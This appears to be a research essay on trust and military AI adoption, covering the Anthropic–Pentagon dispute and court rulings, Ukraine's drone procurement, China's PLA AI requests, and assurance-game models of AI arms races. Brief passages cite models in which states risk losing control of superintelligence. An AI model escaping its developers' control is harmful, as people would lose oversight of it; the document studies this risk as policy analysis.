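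On February 24, 2026, Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities", and gave Anthropic three days to accept the Pentagon's terms. If it refused, the Pentagon would label it a supply chain risk, a designation for companies that might spy on or sabotage the military. Hegseth said the Pentagon could instead declare Claude essential to national security under the Defense Production Act and force Anthropic to supply it without restrictions. Amodei refused publicly on February 26. The next day, an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology.

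Anthropic objected to autonomous weapons mainly because of reliability. Amodei wrote that they "may prove critical for our national defense", but that current models were not reliable enough to run them. On surveillance, Anthropic argued that existing law didn't anticipate what AI makes possible. It also offered to help the Pentagon switch to another supplier.

Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell replied that the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he said was illegal, or in AI weapons that operate without human involvement, the Maryland radio station WFMD reported. The Pentagon objected to letting a supplier decide. Hegseth told Anthropic that other vendors "would never hold any veto power" over the department. *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* (Thayer, 2026), a statement from the pro-Trump America First Policy Institute, accepts that a company may criticize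 the government and decline its business, but similarly argues that the military can't plan around a crucial supplier that reserves control over lawful uses of its product.

This is a reasonable worry for a commander, since soldiers who depend on a program need to know that it will stay available. The Pentagon's position is harder to explain if it never intended either use, because the restrictions would then have had little effect on it. It may have feared a later dispute over something it did want to do. According to the Congressional Research Service, reports that Anthropic had asked how the Pentagon was using Claude had already caused concern inside the department.

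Anthropic sued in two courts on March 9, under different statutes, and the courts reached opposite conclusions.

| | Federal district court, California | Federal appeals court, Washington |
|---|---|---|
| First ruling | March 26: blocked the government's measures for the time being | April 8: refused to suspend the designation, citing the "active military conflict" |
| Main ruling | August 27: the designation was unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's public criticism | September 25: the designation was lawful, by two votes to one |
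| View of the Pentagon's distrust | Nothing showed that Anthropic would sabotage its model | The Pentagon "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might alter Claude to stop it doing authorized work |

Trust was central to both rulings. In California, the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings nobody can fully inspect. It also backed away from its claim that Anthropic could access Claude once the military had installed it. Its remaining argument was that it "cannot trust Anthropic to ensure the integrity of its models". The judge, Rita Lin, found this hard to believe, partly because the Pentagon had kept negotiating with Anthropic after the ban. In Washington, Judge Gregory Katsas held that weighing such risks was the defense secretary's job.

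Katsas's ruling is the one that matters in practice, because it lets the Pentagon keep removing Claude from its systems and barring it from defense work (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the request was still pending in mid-November (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks a rehearing is likely because the full court has reversed rulings in favor of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

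### Did the dispute slow the Pentagon down?

Distrust probably slowed the Pentagon's use of AI a little, mainly because the Pentagon distrusted its supplier. The government chose to remove Claude, a model its own defense secretary had praised, and allowed up to six months for the change, which suggests that Claude was hard to replace quickly.

But the Pentagon soon had alternatives. By May 1, nine weeks after Trump's order, it had reportedly agreed to use models from eight other companies, including Google and xAI, on classified systems, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Government and Anthropic* (2026). These agreements did not necessarily mean the models were running, however, and GenAI.mil had still not reached the secret networks in September.

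Even losing Claude completely might not have reduced the number of strikes. According to official figures for Maven, staff without Claude could process about three times as many targets a day as US forces struck in the first weeks of the war with Iran.

A supplier's restrictions on military use may achieve little even when the Pentagon accepts them, because they depend largely on the military's willingness to honor them. Shortly after the Pentagon's break with Anthropic, OpenAI announced an agreement under which the Pentagon would not use its technology for mass domestic surveillance, to direct autonomous weapons or for high-stakes automated decisions. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Anthropic's Standoff With the Pentagon Is a Test of U.S. Credibility* notes that OpenAI's stated remedy for a violation was to end the contract. A company can only do that if it learns of the violation, and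 Anthropic told the California court that it couldn't see how the Pentagon used Claude.

Employee opposition was less effective than in 2018. Some Google and OpenAI staff filed a court brief supporting Anthropic in March, but their employers went on supplying the Pentagon. One reason may be that several companies now offer similar models, so the military loses less when one company refuses. The government has also made refusal more expensive. Anthropic gave the appeals court evidence that it might lose contracts worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reports Anthropic's argument that the ruling exposes other American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands. If the ruling stands, other suppliers may not voice their doubts.

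### When opinion could matter more

Opinions about military technology can also follow party leaders. In 2023 the Biden administration decided to send Ukraine cluster munitions, which scatter small bombs that can kill civilians years later. A plurality of Democrats came to support the decision, while a majority of Republicans opposed it. Party loyalty seems more likely to explain this than differences in what the two groups knew about the weapons. Military AI could divide people the same way now that a president has attacked an AI company as "radical left". Opposition from one party's voters would then put little pressure on a government of the other party.

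A widely reported mistake by an autonomous weapon might change this. People respond so strongly to the risk of error that such a mistake should increase opposition, particularly if the government had promised that the weapon was accurate. There is little direct evidence yet. Jungherr and colleagues ran their survey before the United States used AI to help select targets in Iran, so repeating it would show whether reports of civilian deaths there changed people's minds. Congress had passed no legislation in response by late April, seven weeks after The Washington Post reported Claude's role in that campaign, but that is a short time to pass a law.

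A government might also avoid a weapon because it expects an outcry, and the public's influence would then not show up in votes or court records. In February 2026, the Pentagon denied that it wanted weapons that operate without human involvement. This is a small sign of such influence, since officials evidently thought it unwise to say otherwise, though they refused to keep that assurance in Anthropic's contract.

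## Do states differ in how fast they adopt because of trust?

States adopt military AI at different speeds, but war and industry probably explain more of the difference than trust does. Ukraine cut its approval time for new drones from a year or two to as little as two weeks because Russia had invaded, not because its leaders had come to trust the technology. Trust had more influence on which drones Ukrainian soldiers kept using. Chinese leaders' distrust of their own officers may give them a reason to buy AI, but it may also corrupt the information that AI needs.

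### What outsiders can compare

Militaries seldom publish how many of their units use AI regularly, so outsiders compare them by fielded systems, spending, doctrine, training and the time from contract to use, any of which can be misleading.

The time from contract to use varies widely within a single country, as Steckler's American examples show. SpektreWorks, a small company, won a $30 million contract in the summer of 2025 for the LUCAS, a cheap attack drone copied from Iran's Shahed, and US forces used it in combat less than a year later. THAAD, a missile defense system, took sixteen years from contract to fielding. Comparing THAAD with a Ukrainian drone would therefore mostly measure the difference between the two weapons.

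Spending is also a poor guide to how fast states adopt military AI. US defense appropriations reached roughly $1 trillion in 2026, but the Pentagon's Replicator drone program fell far short of its target in 2025. Ukraine, with a far smaller budget, expected to receive 3 million first-person-view drones that year. According to Euromaidan Press' *Battlefield math is changing in Ukraine* (2025), that was nearly 2.5 times as many as the year before. Pilots fly these drones through an onboard camera, and most of the drones depend on the pilot's skill, so the figure measures drone adoption more than AI adoption.

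The written doctrines of the American and Chinese militaries hardly differ. Both militaries state that humans will remain responsible for the use of force, and both are buying software that speeds up decisions.

| State | AI in use, on display or planned | Main pressure to adopt it |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Maven targeting software, office chatbots | Competition with China |
| Ukraine | Guidance modules on attack drones, Delta decision-support software | Invasion by a larger army |
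| Russia | Drones that, according to Ukraine, choose their final target | Ukrainian jamming |
| China | Uncrewed vehicles and jets, prototypes of command software | American strength at sea and in space |
| Israel | Lavender and Gospel, decision-support systems for targeting | Hostile neighbors, small population |
| South Korea | A semi-autonomous sentry gun designed for its northern border | North Korea |
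| France | AI as a priority in its 2017 defense strategy | Keeping its edge over possible enemies |

The pressures in the last column could explain much of the pattern even if trust played no part, and so could wealth and industry. Israel has money, technology companies, few soldiers and hostile neighbors, and any of these could account for its early interest. In 2017 Lieutenant Colonel Nurit Cohen Inger, who headed the Israeli unit that assessed AI for the military, already expected it to influence "every step and small decision in a conflict".

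National attitudes look too similar to explain large differences in how fast states adopt military AI. In the survey by Jungherr and colleagues, public support varied far more within countries than between them. However, the survey left out Ukraine, Russia and Israel, and it asked citizens, not soldiers.

### Ukraine before and after the invasion

Ukraine is a better test than most comparisons between countries because its adoption sped up abruptly while much else about the country stayed the same. The table shows the average time for each stage of getting a new weapon to the front. The figures come from CSIS's *How Ukraine Rebuilt Its Military Acquisition System Around Commercial Technology*, which Kateryna Bondar based on interviews and years as an adviser in the Ukrainian government.

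| Stage | Before the 2022 invasion | Since the invasion |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding what the army needs | 3–6 months | Weeks to a few months |
| Designing and building a prototype | 3–20 years | A few weeks to 6 months |
| Testing and approval | 1–2 years | Up to 3 months, often 2 weeks for drones |
| Signing a contract | 6–12 months | 1–6 months |
| Manufacture and delivery | 2–5 years | 3–12 months |

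If the stages run one after another, the whole process used to take about 7 to 28 years and now takes six months to two and a half years. Faster approval accounts for about 15 percent of the time saved at the short end of these ranges and about 7 percent at the long end. Most of the time saved came from building prototypes and delivering orders faster, which have little to do with soldiers' trust in AI.

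Approval matters for trust because tests give soldiers a reason to rely on a weapon they have never used. Before 2022, the army could buy a new weapon in quantity only after it had passed factory tests and then state trials before a military commission. Now the weapon needs only the last step of the old procedure, an approval for limited use in battle. The manufacturer submits five documents and a ministry commission reviews them. For drones, a directorate of the General Staff runs the tests and issues the approval itself. These approvals are valid only in wartime, and officials expect the full procedure to return afterwards.

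In 2026 Ukraine's Ministry of Defence went further, announcing in *Ministry of Defence streamlines weapons codification* that a manufacturer's own quality certificate is now enough for the state to buy tactical drones, without additional state oversight. But approval doesn't guarantee a quick sale. Of the drone types the ministry registered in 2024, 41 percent won their first contract within three months, according to *The Ministry of Defence expedites the procurement process*.

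In Ukraine, much of the judging of drones now happens at the front. Military units can buy drones themselves with state or local budget money, and engineers change the designs after talking to the soldiers who fly them. Ukraine now relies less on trust in state testers and more on trust gained from using a particular product. A drone that units distrust loses customers, but this doesn't protect the first unit to fly a bad one.

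Distrust also sped up adoption in Ukraine, where the government had good reason to distrust its own arms industry. Between 2014 and 2020, the state met only 13 percent of the General Staff's requests for new or upgraded equipment. About a fifth of the research projects active in 2020 had run for 20 years or more with few results, and officials told CSIS that many such programs mainly served corruption. After the invasion, the government turned to private companies. By the ministry's count, Ukraine had seven drone manufacturers at the start of the invasion and now has more than 500.

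The timing suggests that a severe threat drove most of the change. Ukraine had been fighting in the Donbas since 2014, but its procurement stayed slow and largely Soviet in character, and sped up only when the state's survival was in question. The threat wasn't the only change, however, since foreign aid also arrived and commercial drones were much better in 2022 than in 2014.

Trust doesn't seem to have come before adoption in Ukraine. Senior leaders resisted small piloted attack drones and later fiber-optic drones, which stay connected to the pilot by a cable that jammers can't cut. Russia gained an early advantage before demand from the front overrode the leaders' doubts. In August 2025, Oleksandr Syrskyi, Ukraine's commander-in-chief, described widespread adoption with limited trust when he said AI was in use almost everywhere but "can make mistakes".

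### Why Ukraine still trains so many pilots

Ukraine's AI has not replaced its pilots. A London School of Economics study (LSE, 2026) reports that the country trained tens of thousands of operators of uncrewed systems in four years of war. ArmyInform's *In 2025, the aviation personnel training system was scaled up* (2026) reports that more than 5,000 drone operators were trained in 2025 with the help of private and state schools. The manufacturer Skyfall says its own schools have trained more than 20,000 since 2023, according to Kyiv Post's *So Where Does Ukraine Get So Many 'Ace' Drone Pilots From?*. Skyfall's total includes experienced pilots learning a new aircraft, so the two figures don't count the same people.

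AI reduces the skill each pilot needs. Shashank Joshi, The Economist's defense editor, told Jordan Schneider of the newsletter ChinaTalk that highly trained Ukrainian pilots in elite units hit their target up to 70 or 75 percent of the time without AI. With AI guidance, he said, pilots exceed 80 percent after about half an hour of training. An average pilot with AI can therefore match an elite pilot without it, at least against targets the software recognizes.

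This form of AI requires little trust. A person still launches the drone, flies it most of the way and usually picks the target, and the alternative is often a drone that loses its signal and crashes. Ukraine's speed is therefore good evidence that an army under threat will adopt narrow AI without much trust in it. It is weaker evidence about software that recommends where to send a brigade, because a bad recommendation could do far more harm than losing a drone.

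### Two arguments about rulers who distrust their officers

Differences in trust might still affect adoption through politics, because some rulers fear their own armies. Scholars have drawn opposite conclusions about what such rulers will do with AI.

According to the replacement argument, a ruler who distrusts officers and soldiers will welcome machines that need fewer of them, because fewer people could then join a coup and a single loyal headquarters could run the software. Horowitz suggested this in 2018 as a reason for autocracies to want military AI.

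The information argument, which builds on research into armies before AI, holds that the same ruler will struggle to use AI well. In *The Dictator's Army* (2015), the political scientist Caitlin Talmadge argued that rulers who fear coups make their armies fight worse by promoting officers for loyalty, restricting training, centralizing command and keeping units from sharing information. Using AI well requires nearly the opposite. Units must train with the software, commanders must be allowed to act on its output, and accurate data must come from everywhere in the force.

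Talmadge's cases also show why "autocracy" is too broad a category. North Vietnam was a dictatorship, but its leaders had less reason to fear a coup than South Vietnam's did, and its army fought better. So the information argument applies to rulers who fear their officers, and an autocrat with a loyal army might have no disadvantage.

Both arguments could be right about the same country. A frightened ruler might buy a lot of AI and then get poor results from it. The purchases would support the replacement argument, but testing the information argument would require evidence of how well the AI performs, which is what such a state is most likely to hide.

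Russia doesn't fit the replacement argument neatly. It is fielding increasingly autonomous drones, but it also aims to train 1.5 million drone operators by 2030, at thousands of facilities, according to LSE. A government that mainly wanted to depend on fewer people would hardly plan to train so many. Jamming is a simpler explanation for Russia's interest in autonomy, and Ukraine, a democracy, has the same interest.

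Democracies also want machines that need fewer people. The Australian general Mick Ryan has argued that AI and robots could make up for his country's small population. Joshi sees a similar attraction for European armies, which have shrunk and have few reserves to replace their losses. A wish to use fewer soldiers is therefore weak evidence that a ruler distrusts them. An effort to replace the judgment of officers in particular would be stronger evidence, and researchers think they may see one in China.

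### Is China buying AI because its leaders distrust its officers?

In January 2026, China's defense ministry announced investigations of Zhang Youxia and Liu Zhenli, the last two Chinese military leaders with substantial operational experience. The Central Military Commission, which commands the armed forces, now has two members instead of seven: Xi Jinping and an officer who made his career in discipline inspection. Lim (2026) argues in *China's Military Says AI Can't Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That* that the purges and China's interest in military AI are connected, because Xi doubts the competence of the army he is trying to control and AI might make up for the commanders he has removed.

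Requests from the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's military, offer some evidence that trust affects how fast states adopt AI. Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026), in *China's Military AI Wish List*, examined more than 9,000 AI-related requests that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024. These included requests for software to support command, a system that could control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances above 200 miles, and software to predict how world events would develop. Probasco and colleagues think the PLA may want such tools partly because it doesn't trust its officers to make good decisions.

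That motive is an inference, and the United States, Israel and Ukraine also use decision-support software without a comparable purge. Most of the requests had small budgets, and many had deadlines of three to six months, which suggests they were for experiments. The researchers excluded classified documents and didn't try to measure adoption. Their study shows that China is trying out military AI quickly, but not how much of it reaches the troops.

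Lim used keyword searches to look for the idea of AI replacing commanders in articles published from 2018 to mid-2026 in the PLA Daily, the military's official newspaper, and found the opposite message. The number of articles that explicitly leave the final decision to a human commander rose from 45 in 2018 to 153 in 2025. Coverage linking AI to command also roughly tripled, so the newspaper's position stayed steady as the subject grew. Its writers mostly defend the commander's role on operational grounds, arguing that only a person can bear responsibility for war.

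The newspaper publishes nothing without official permission, so these articles can't show what officers privately believe. Officers may also be using them to defend their own standing against software or politicians. Still, if Xi wants AI to replace commanders' judgment, the military has not publicly endorsed the idea, and officers who must use the software may resist it.

### What Chinese defense writers doubt

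Chinese specialists have many of the same worries about AI as their American counterparts. Bresnick (2024), in *China's Military AI Roadblocks*, read 130 Chinese journal articles on military AI from 2020 to 2022 and focused on the 59 that discussed obstacles to developing or using the technology. Twenty of the 59 were by authors at the PLA or its academies, and 16 were from the defense industry. The authors were enthusiastic about what AI might eventually do, but many doubted that current systems were good enough.

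They make the familiar complaints that users can't see why a neural network recommends something, that an enemy can fool it with altered inputs, and that it may fail in conditions its training data didn't cover. Some authors worried that an unreliable system could start or escalate a war. Bresnick also concludes that soldiers who don't trust a system will use it badly or not at all.

Other problems are more specific to China. The PLA has not fought a war in over four decades, so it has little combat data, and some of its data comes from exercises less intense than real fighting. Writers at the Dalian Naval Academy complained that some military data exists only on paper. The services also have trouble sharing the data they have.

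The writers also noted that China lacked common standards for testing military AI, that trials were expensive, and that nobody could test an autonomous weapon in every situation it might meet. People find it hard to trust a system when nobody can verify its intelligence. Some of the writers wanted standard datasets for testing AI-enabled missiles, dedicated test sites for uncrewed equipment, and tests of whole networks of weapons as well as of each part.

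A shortage of people who understand AI could also slow China, even if its leaders trusted the technology completely, though there is less evidence for this. Bresnick, in *China Bets Big on Military AI*, considers it unclear whether the PLA has the skilled workforce to build world-class military AI. Nouwens (2025), in *AI and the PLA's New Revolution in Military Affairs*, lists a lack of talent and of trustworthy data among the main obstacles to using AI for command.

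These doubts don't prove that China is moving slowly. Bresnick chose the 59 articles because they discussed obstacles. Many of the writers probably had no access to secret programs, and they wrote before chatbots became widespread. But criticizing the PLA in print carries professional risks, so the published doubts may be milder than the private ones. The doubts also did not stop the buying, since the 9,000 requests came in the following two years. The Emerging Technology Observatory's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* reports that in August 2025 a PLA unit asked for software built on a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek to translate, draft documents and analyze flight paths. Another request was for a DeepSeek-based system to command groups of uncrewed vehicles.

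Evidence on what states have fielded is much weaker than evidence on what they buy. China showed uncrewed ground vehicles, underwater drones and autonomous jets at a parade in September 2025. QOSHE's *China's AI Arsenal* (2026), a copy of a Foreign Affairs article by Bresnick, Probasco and McFaul, warns that Chinese state media may oversell such systems. It adds that a force must train operators quickly and keep its drones from destroying one another, which a parade can't demonstrate. Nouwens concludes that open sources are not good enough to measure how far the PLA has integrated AI, and considers AI-enabled command a distant prospect. So nobody outside China can say with much confidence whether it is adopting military AI faster than the United States.

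### Does bad news reach the software?

The information argument depends on what officers report upward. PLA intelligence officers are often reluctant to give their leaders unfiltered assessments, according to *AI Dependence and Political Blind Spots Undermine Beijing's War Strategy* (2025), from the Foreign Policy Research Institute, an American think tank. Purges give officers another reason to send up only good news. At the end of 2025, the Central Military Commission issued rules against "false war-preparedness" and "fabricated training results", so it evidently believes some units exaggerate.

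Software would pass the exaggeration on. Suppose ten brigades have 100 vehicles each, of which only 60 work, but every commander reports 90. A planning system that adds up the reports would design an attack around 900 vehicles when 600 are available. The plan may look more trustworthy than any single officer's report because it comes from a computer and covers the whole force.

Lim searched the PLA Daily for discussion of this problem. Its writers often discuss data quality, and 24 articles mentioned fabricated data in the first half of 2026, up from 6 in all of 2025. But Lim found no article that connected officers' fear of punishment to the quality of the data that military AI depends on. The writers may not have noticed the connection or may not be free to mention it, and either way the military can't discuss a remedy in its own newspaper.

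Lim notes, however, that bad reporting harms AI that relies on what people write, such as software that uses readiness reports, supply records or personnel files. It does much less harm to AI that relies on sensors, such as drone target recognition or submarine tracking. A state whose officers are afraid to tell the truth could therefore have excellent guided drones and poor command software. Russia's progress with autonomous drones is consistent with this, but the public evidence on Russian and Chinese command software is not as good.

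Centralized control might also cancel out the software's speed. Larry Wortzel, an American specialist on the Chinese military, told The Washington Times (2025) that the PLA gives political commissars, the Communist Party's representatives in each unit, the same rank as commanders. Two people who must agree may take longer to act on a recommendation than the software took to make it. A ruler could avoid this delay by letting the system act alone, but would then have to trust software that Chinese specialists consider unreliable.

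Democracies have similar problems, as the US Army's long attachment to the Shadow drone shows. American military data is also in poor condition. Steckler reports that the official running an Army AI project said in 2024 that its data was scattered and unlabeled, and that the Navy keeps only a tiny share of the data its ships produce. A Chinese officer who reports bad news probably takes a greater personal risk than an American one, but a planning system with false or missing data will fail in either army.

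### Data that would separate trust from threat

This comparison has too few cases to isolate the effect of trust. At least four factors could explain a state's speed: trust, threat, wealth and industry. Even if researchers rated each one only as high or low, there would be 16 combinations, and the seven states in the table could fill at most seven. They would fill fewer, because rich states usually have strong industries and threatened states often build them. Secrecy also makes the ratings uncertain. Armies at war have reasons to exaggerate their successes, and China publishes what it wants to buy but not what its soldiers use.

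A better comparison would follow one product through several armies. The Pentagon's Drone Dominance competition has begun to make this possible. The Ukrainian manufacturer SkyFall and a British partner won its first phase with a fiber-optic drone. If American units receive a drone that Ukrainian units already fly, differences in how they use it can't come from the drone itself. This drone isn't an AI system, but researchers could study a shared guidance module in the same way.

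For each army, researchers would need the dates of the contract, the delivery and the first regular use, and the share of units still using the product a year later. They could learn most about trust from the last figure, because supply problems should matter less by then. They would also need to ask soldiers in every country the same questions about their trust in AI and their knowledge of it before the product arrived.

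China is unlikely to allow such surveys. Its procurement records might offer a substitute, because a unit that tries a system in 2024 and later orders more of it, along with training and maintenance, has presumably found it useful. A trial with no later order would be harder to interpret, because the system may have failed, the officers may have distrusted it, or the PLA may have made the next purchase in secret.

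If the fighting stops, Ukraine could provide the cleanest test of whether trust or threat sustains adoption. Its wartime approvals will lapse and the threat will probably fall, but its companies and many of its experienced pilots will remain. If units keep using AI-guided drones when they no longer have to, experience has probably given them lasting trust. If use collapses although the drones are still available and affordable, the threat had probably kept it high.

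## Does a trust gap between rivals speed up an arms race or calm it?

A trust gap exists when soldiers in one army trust their AI more than soldiers in a rival army trust theirs, and use it more as a result. The gap could calm the state that adopts AI faster, which has less to fear, but it should worry the slower one. It seems more likely to speed up an arms race than to calm it, because one worried state can draw the other into racing and because the faster state often can't tell that its rival is behind. A state that could survive falling behind, for instance because it has a secure nuclear arsenal, has much less reason to hurry.

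### Is there an arms race?

Paul Scharre, who led the Pentagon team behind the first US policy on autonomous weapons, has long denied that there is an AI arms race. In *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021), he used the scholar Michael Wallace's definition of an arms race, in which two rivals' military spending grows abnormally fast at the same time because of their rivalry. Military spending normally grows by 4 to 5 percent a year after inflation, but in an arms race it grows by more than 10 percent, and sometimes by as much as 25. In 2020, the Pentagon spent about $5 billion on AI research and development, or 0.7 percent of its budget, which Scharre considered far too little to count as an arms race.

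In October 2025 Scharre told the podcast host Luisa Rodriguez that AI still made up only about 1 percent of the US defense budget. He described the contest with China as a competition in adoption and said the military that learns to use AI best will win.

Budgets since 2020 mostly support Scharre. US defense spending rose from a little over $700 billion in 2020 to about $1 trillion in 2026, or roughly 6 percent a year before inflation. If AI's share was still 1 percent in 2026, the Pentagon spent about $10 billion on it, twice the 2020 figure, or 12 percent more each year before inflation. On that assumption, AI spending grew faster than the rest of the budget, but from a small base. Both AI figures are rough because AI is a component of many programs, so analysts can't count it the way they count ships.

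People who do see an arms race can point to more recent decisions. The White House asked for a 13 percent increase in defense spending for 2026. That is above Wallace's threshold, but it covers only one year and much more than AI. China announced a 7.2 percent increase for 2025. American policy has also become more urgent, with the Pentagon's recent AI contracts and Hegseth's promise of an "AI-first" military.

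The sums would be much larger if they included company spending. In 2025 Eddie Wu, the chief executive of the Chinese company Alibaba, announced a plan to invest more than $53 billion to reach superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds human abilities in nearly every field. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) reports that the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, cited Wu's plan as a reason for the United States not to pause alone. Scharre argued in 2021 that most private AI spending doesn't go into weapons, but that argument is weaker now that armed forces use so much commercial AI.

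Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution says in *China's Not the Problem. We Are*, a 2026 New York Times podcast episode, that it is hard to speak of a race between the United States and China because they want very different things from AI.

Ukraine and Russia come closer to the ordinary meaning of an arms race, since each keeps changing its drones in response to the other. But Wallace asked whether arms races lead to war, and these two countries are already at war.

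Scharre prefers the term "security dilemma" for the United States and China. He considers talk of a race dangerous in itself, because a state that believes it is in one may take risks it would otherwise avoid. His point about adoption also makes trust more relevant. If the two countries are competing over use rather than spending, a force whose soldiers don't trust its software enough to use it is losing, whatever its budget.

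### The assurance game

The political scientist Andrew Kydd defines trust between states as one state's belief that the other would rather return cooperation than exploit it. The belief is a probability, so a government can have 30 percent or 80 percent trust in a rival. This is separate from soldiers' trust in their machines, but both affect whether a state adopts military AI.

The standard model of that decision is the assurance game, or stag hunt. Two hunters can catch a stag only if both wait for it, and either can catch a hare alone. Each prefers to wait, provided the other does too. Suppose two states must each either hold back, keeping autonomous weapons out of service until full trials are over, or race, fielding them as soon as possible. The invented payoffs below are for one state, and higher is better.

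| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Hold back** | 3 | 0 |
| **Race** | 2 | 1 |

Let p be the probability that the rival holds back. Holding back is then worth 3p on average, because the state gets 3 if the rival also holds back and nothing if it doesn't. Racing is worth 2p + 1(1 − p), which equals 1 + p. Holding back is at least as good as racing when

3p ≥ 1 + p, or p ≥ 1/2.

A state that sees a 60 percent chance that its rival will hold back does the same, while one that sees a 40 percent chance races, although both would prefer that nobody raced.

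Soldiers' trust in AI enters through the zero, which is the payoff for being left behind. A rival whose soldiers leave their AI unused won't get far ahead, so falling behind it costs less. A rival that adopts quickly can do more damage with its lead. If L stands for the payoff for being left behind, the condition becomes

p ≥ (1 − L) / (2 − L).

| How fast the rival adopts | Payoff for being left behind (L) | Trust needed to hold back |
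|---|---|---|
| Slowly | 0.5 | 1/3 |
| At medium speed | 0 | 1/2 |
| Fast | −1 | 2/3 |

Two slow adopters need only a little trust in each other, while two fast ones need a lot. This supports the hypothesis that distrust of AI slows an arms race, as long as both sides share it.

### When only one side is slow

Suppose that State A's soldiers trust their AI and State B's do not, and that each government sees a 1/2 chance that the other will hold back. A faces a slow rival and will hold back if that chance is at least 1/3, so it does. B faces a fast rival and needs a chance of at least 2/3, so it races. Once A sees B racing, its estimate of the chance that B will hold back drops toward zero, below even A's low threshold, and A races too. If both had adopted at medium speed, a 1/2 chance would have been just enough for both to hold back. The gap caused the race even though neither government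 became more hostile.

A can ignore B only if B is so slow that B's racing does A no harm. In the formula, A's threshold reaches zero when L rises to 1, because being left behind is then no worse than racing.

B might also decide that racing is pointless because A would win anyway. A mutual race might then be worth 0 to B, instead of the 1 assumed earlier. In that case, holding back is worth 4p − 1 and racing is worth 2p, so B's threshold falls from 2/3 back to 1/2. The urge to hurry should therefore be strongest in states that are behind but think they can catch up. States that don't think so may look for alternatives, as most naval powers did when they bought submarines instead of aircraft carriers.

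Roussel and colleagues' model, in which two states decide whether to pause or race toward superintelligence, has a similar result. The outcome depends mainly on how bad the states think losing control of such a system would be, compared with the prize for winning, and on how far apart they are in the race. Both pause if they fear losing control enough, and both race if they fear it little. The temptation to race is greatest when they are nearly level. Between these extremes, the states face either an assurance game or what Roussel and colleagues call subversion, in which the leader pauses and the laggard races to overtake it.

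A gap can therefore help as well as hurt, because both rivals are most likely to sprint when they are neck and neck. But with a gap, the danger shifts to the laggard. The gap in this model combines computing power, research progress and national wealth, so the result applies to a gap in soldiers' trust only by analogy.

Human players have behaved similarly. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher et al., 2024) found that powerful actors are easily tempted to see AI as a race. In its games, the runners-up regularly turned to direct military conflict. Players don't suffer the consequences of a war, so they may be quicker to start one than a real government would be.

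### Is restraint really the better prize?

The assurance game applies only if each state prefers mutual restraint to racing alone. If racing alone is worth 4 instead of 2, each state does better by racing whatever its rival does. It gets 4 rather than 3 if the rival holds back, and 1 rather than 0 if the rival races. This is the prisoner's dilemma, in which trust can't help because each side really would exploit the other.

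Katzke and Futerman (2025) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that a race to superintelligence is an assurance game, which they call a trust dilemma. They reason that if superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, which is the usual reason for racing, then building it is also extremely dangerous for the state that does so. Rivals would have grounds to attack its data centers before it finished. The state might lose control of a system stronger than any army. If it kept control, the few people in charge could overpower their own democracy. A state that weighs these risks should prefer that nobody builds superintelligence.

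That argument is much weaker for ordinary military AI. A state that alone has good drone guidance has better drones and barely faces these three risks. Competition over such systems may be closer to a prisoner's dilemma, in which states hold back because they expect retaliation or have little to gain. Assurances of good intentions would not matter there, but a trust gap still would, because it affects how much each state can gain by racing.

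### Can distrustful states reassure each other?

When two states in an assurance game distrust each other, one can try to prove its good intentions through costly signals. Kydd (2000), in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation*, showed that this works if trustworthy states are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks to cooperate. A state that makes a real concession gives up a chance to exploit the other side, which matters to a hostile state but not to a well-meaning one. Kydd later argued that well-meaning states can always find a concession of the right size, however suspicious they are at first. His main example is Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev's withdrawals from Europe in the late 1980s, which eventually convinced even wary Americans.

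Yoder and Haynes (2020), in *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*, tested the idea on 321 people, nearly all of them undergraduates. A computer paired the players at random and secretly made each one benign or hostile. Players knew their own type and the chance that their partner was benign (1/3, 1/2 or 2/3). A benign player earned $1 if both cooperated, 67 cents for defecting alone, 33 cents if both defected and nothing for cooperating alone. Hostile players earned most by defecting against a cooperator. Each pair played two rounds, with first-round stakes ranging from one-fifth to twice those of the second.

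Kydd's mechanism worked, but less well than in theory. When the first round was nearly worthless, hostile players cooperated too, so benign players sent fewer than 60 percent of the cooperative signals. At double stakes, benign players sent nearly 85 percent of them, but many were too afraid to cooperate. Two benign players were most likely to cooperate in the second round when the first-round stakes were intermediate.

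When initial trust was low, with only a 1/3 chance of facing a benign partner, 60 to 80 percent of benign pairs failed to cooperate in the second round, even with middling first-round stakes. Kydd's theory implies that at least some of those stakes should have led them to cooperate. Students playing for a dollar may behave differently from heads of government, but governments have more to lose and may be even more cautious.

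A hostile government can easily give a speech about responsible AI, so a speech should not reassure its rivals. Delaying a useful weapon for longer trials should be more convincing, because the government goes without the weapon in the meantime. But the rival has to be able to see the delay, which is difficult with software.

### A slow army can look fast

Scharre told Rodriguez that one state can count another's aircraft and tanks but can't easily tell, without fighting, whether the other's drone-swarm software is better than its own. Trust inside the other army is even harder to see. A foreign analyst who knew only how many Pentagon workers have access to chatbots would overestimate regular use several times over, and the US Army's published praise for its Shadow drones would have been just as misleading. American analysts face the same problem when they watch China's parades.

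In the assurance game, this mistake alone can start a race. Suppose that B adopts slowly, but its announcements lead A to believe that it adopts fast. A then thinks it needs a trust level of 2/3 when 1/3 would be enough. If A's trust level is p = 1/2, it races when it could safely have held back.

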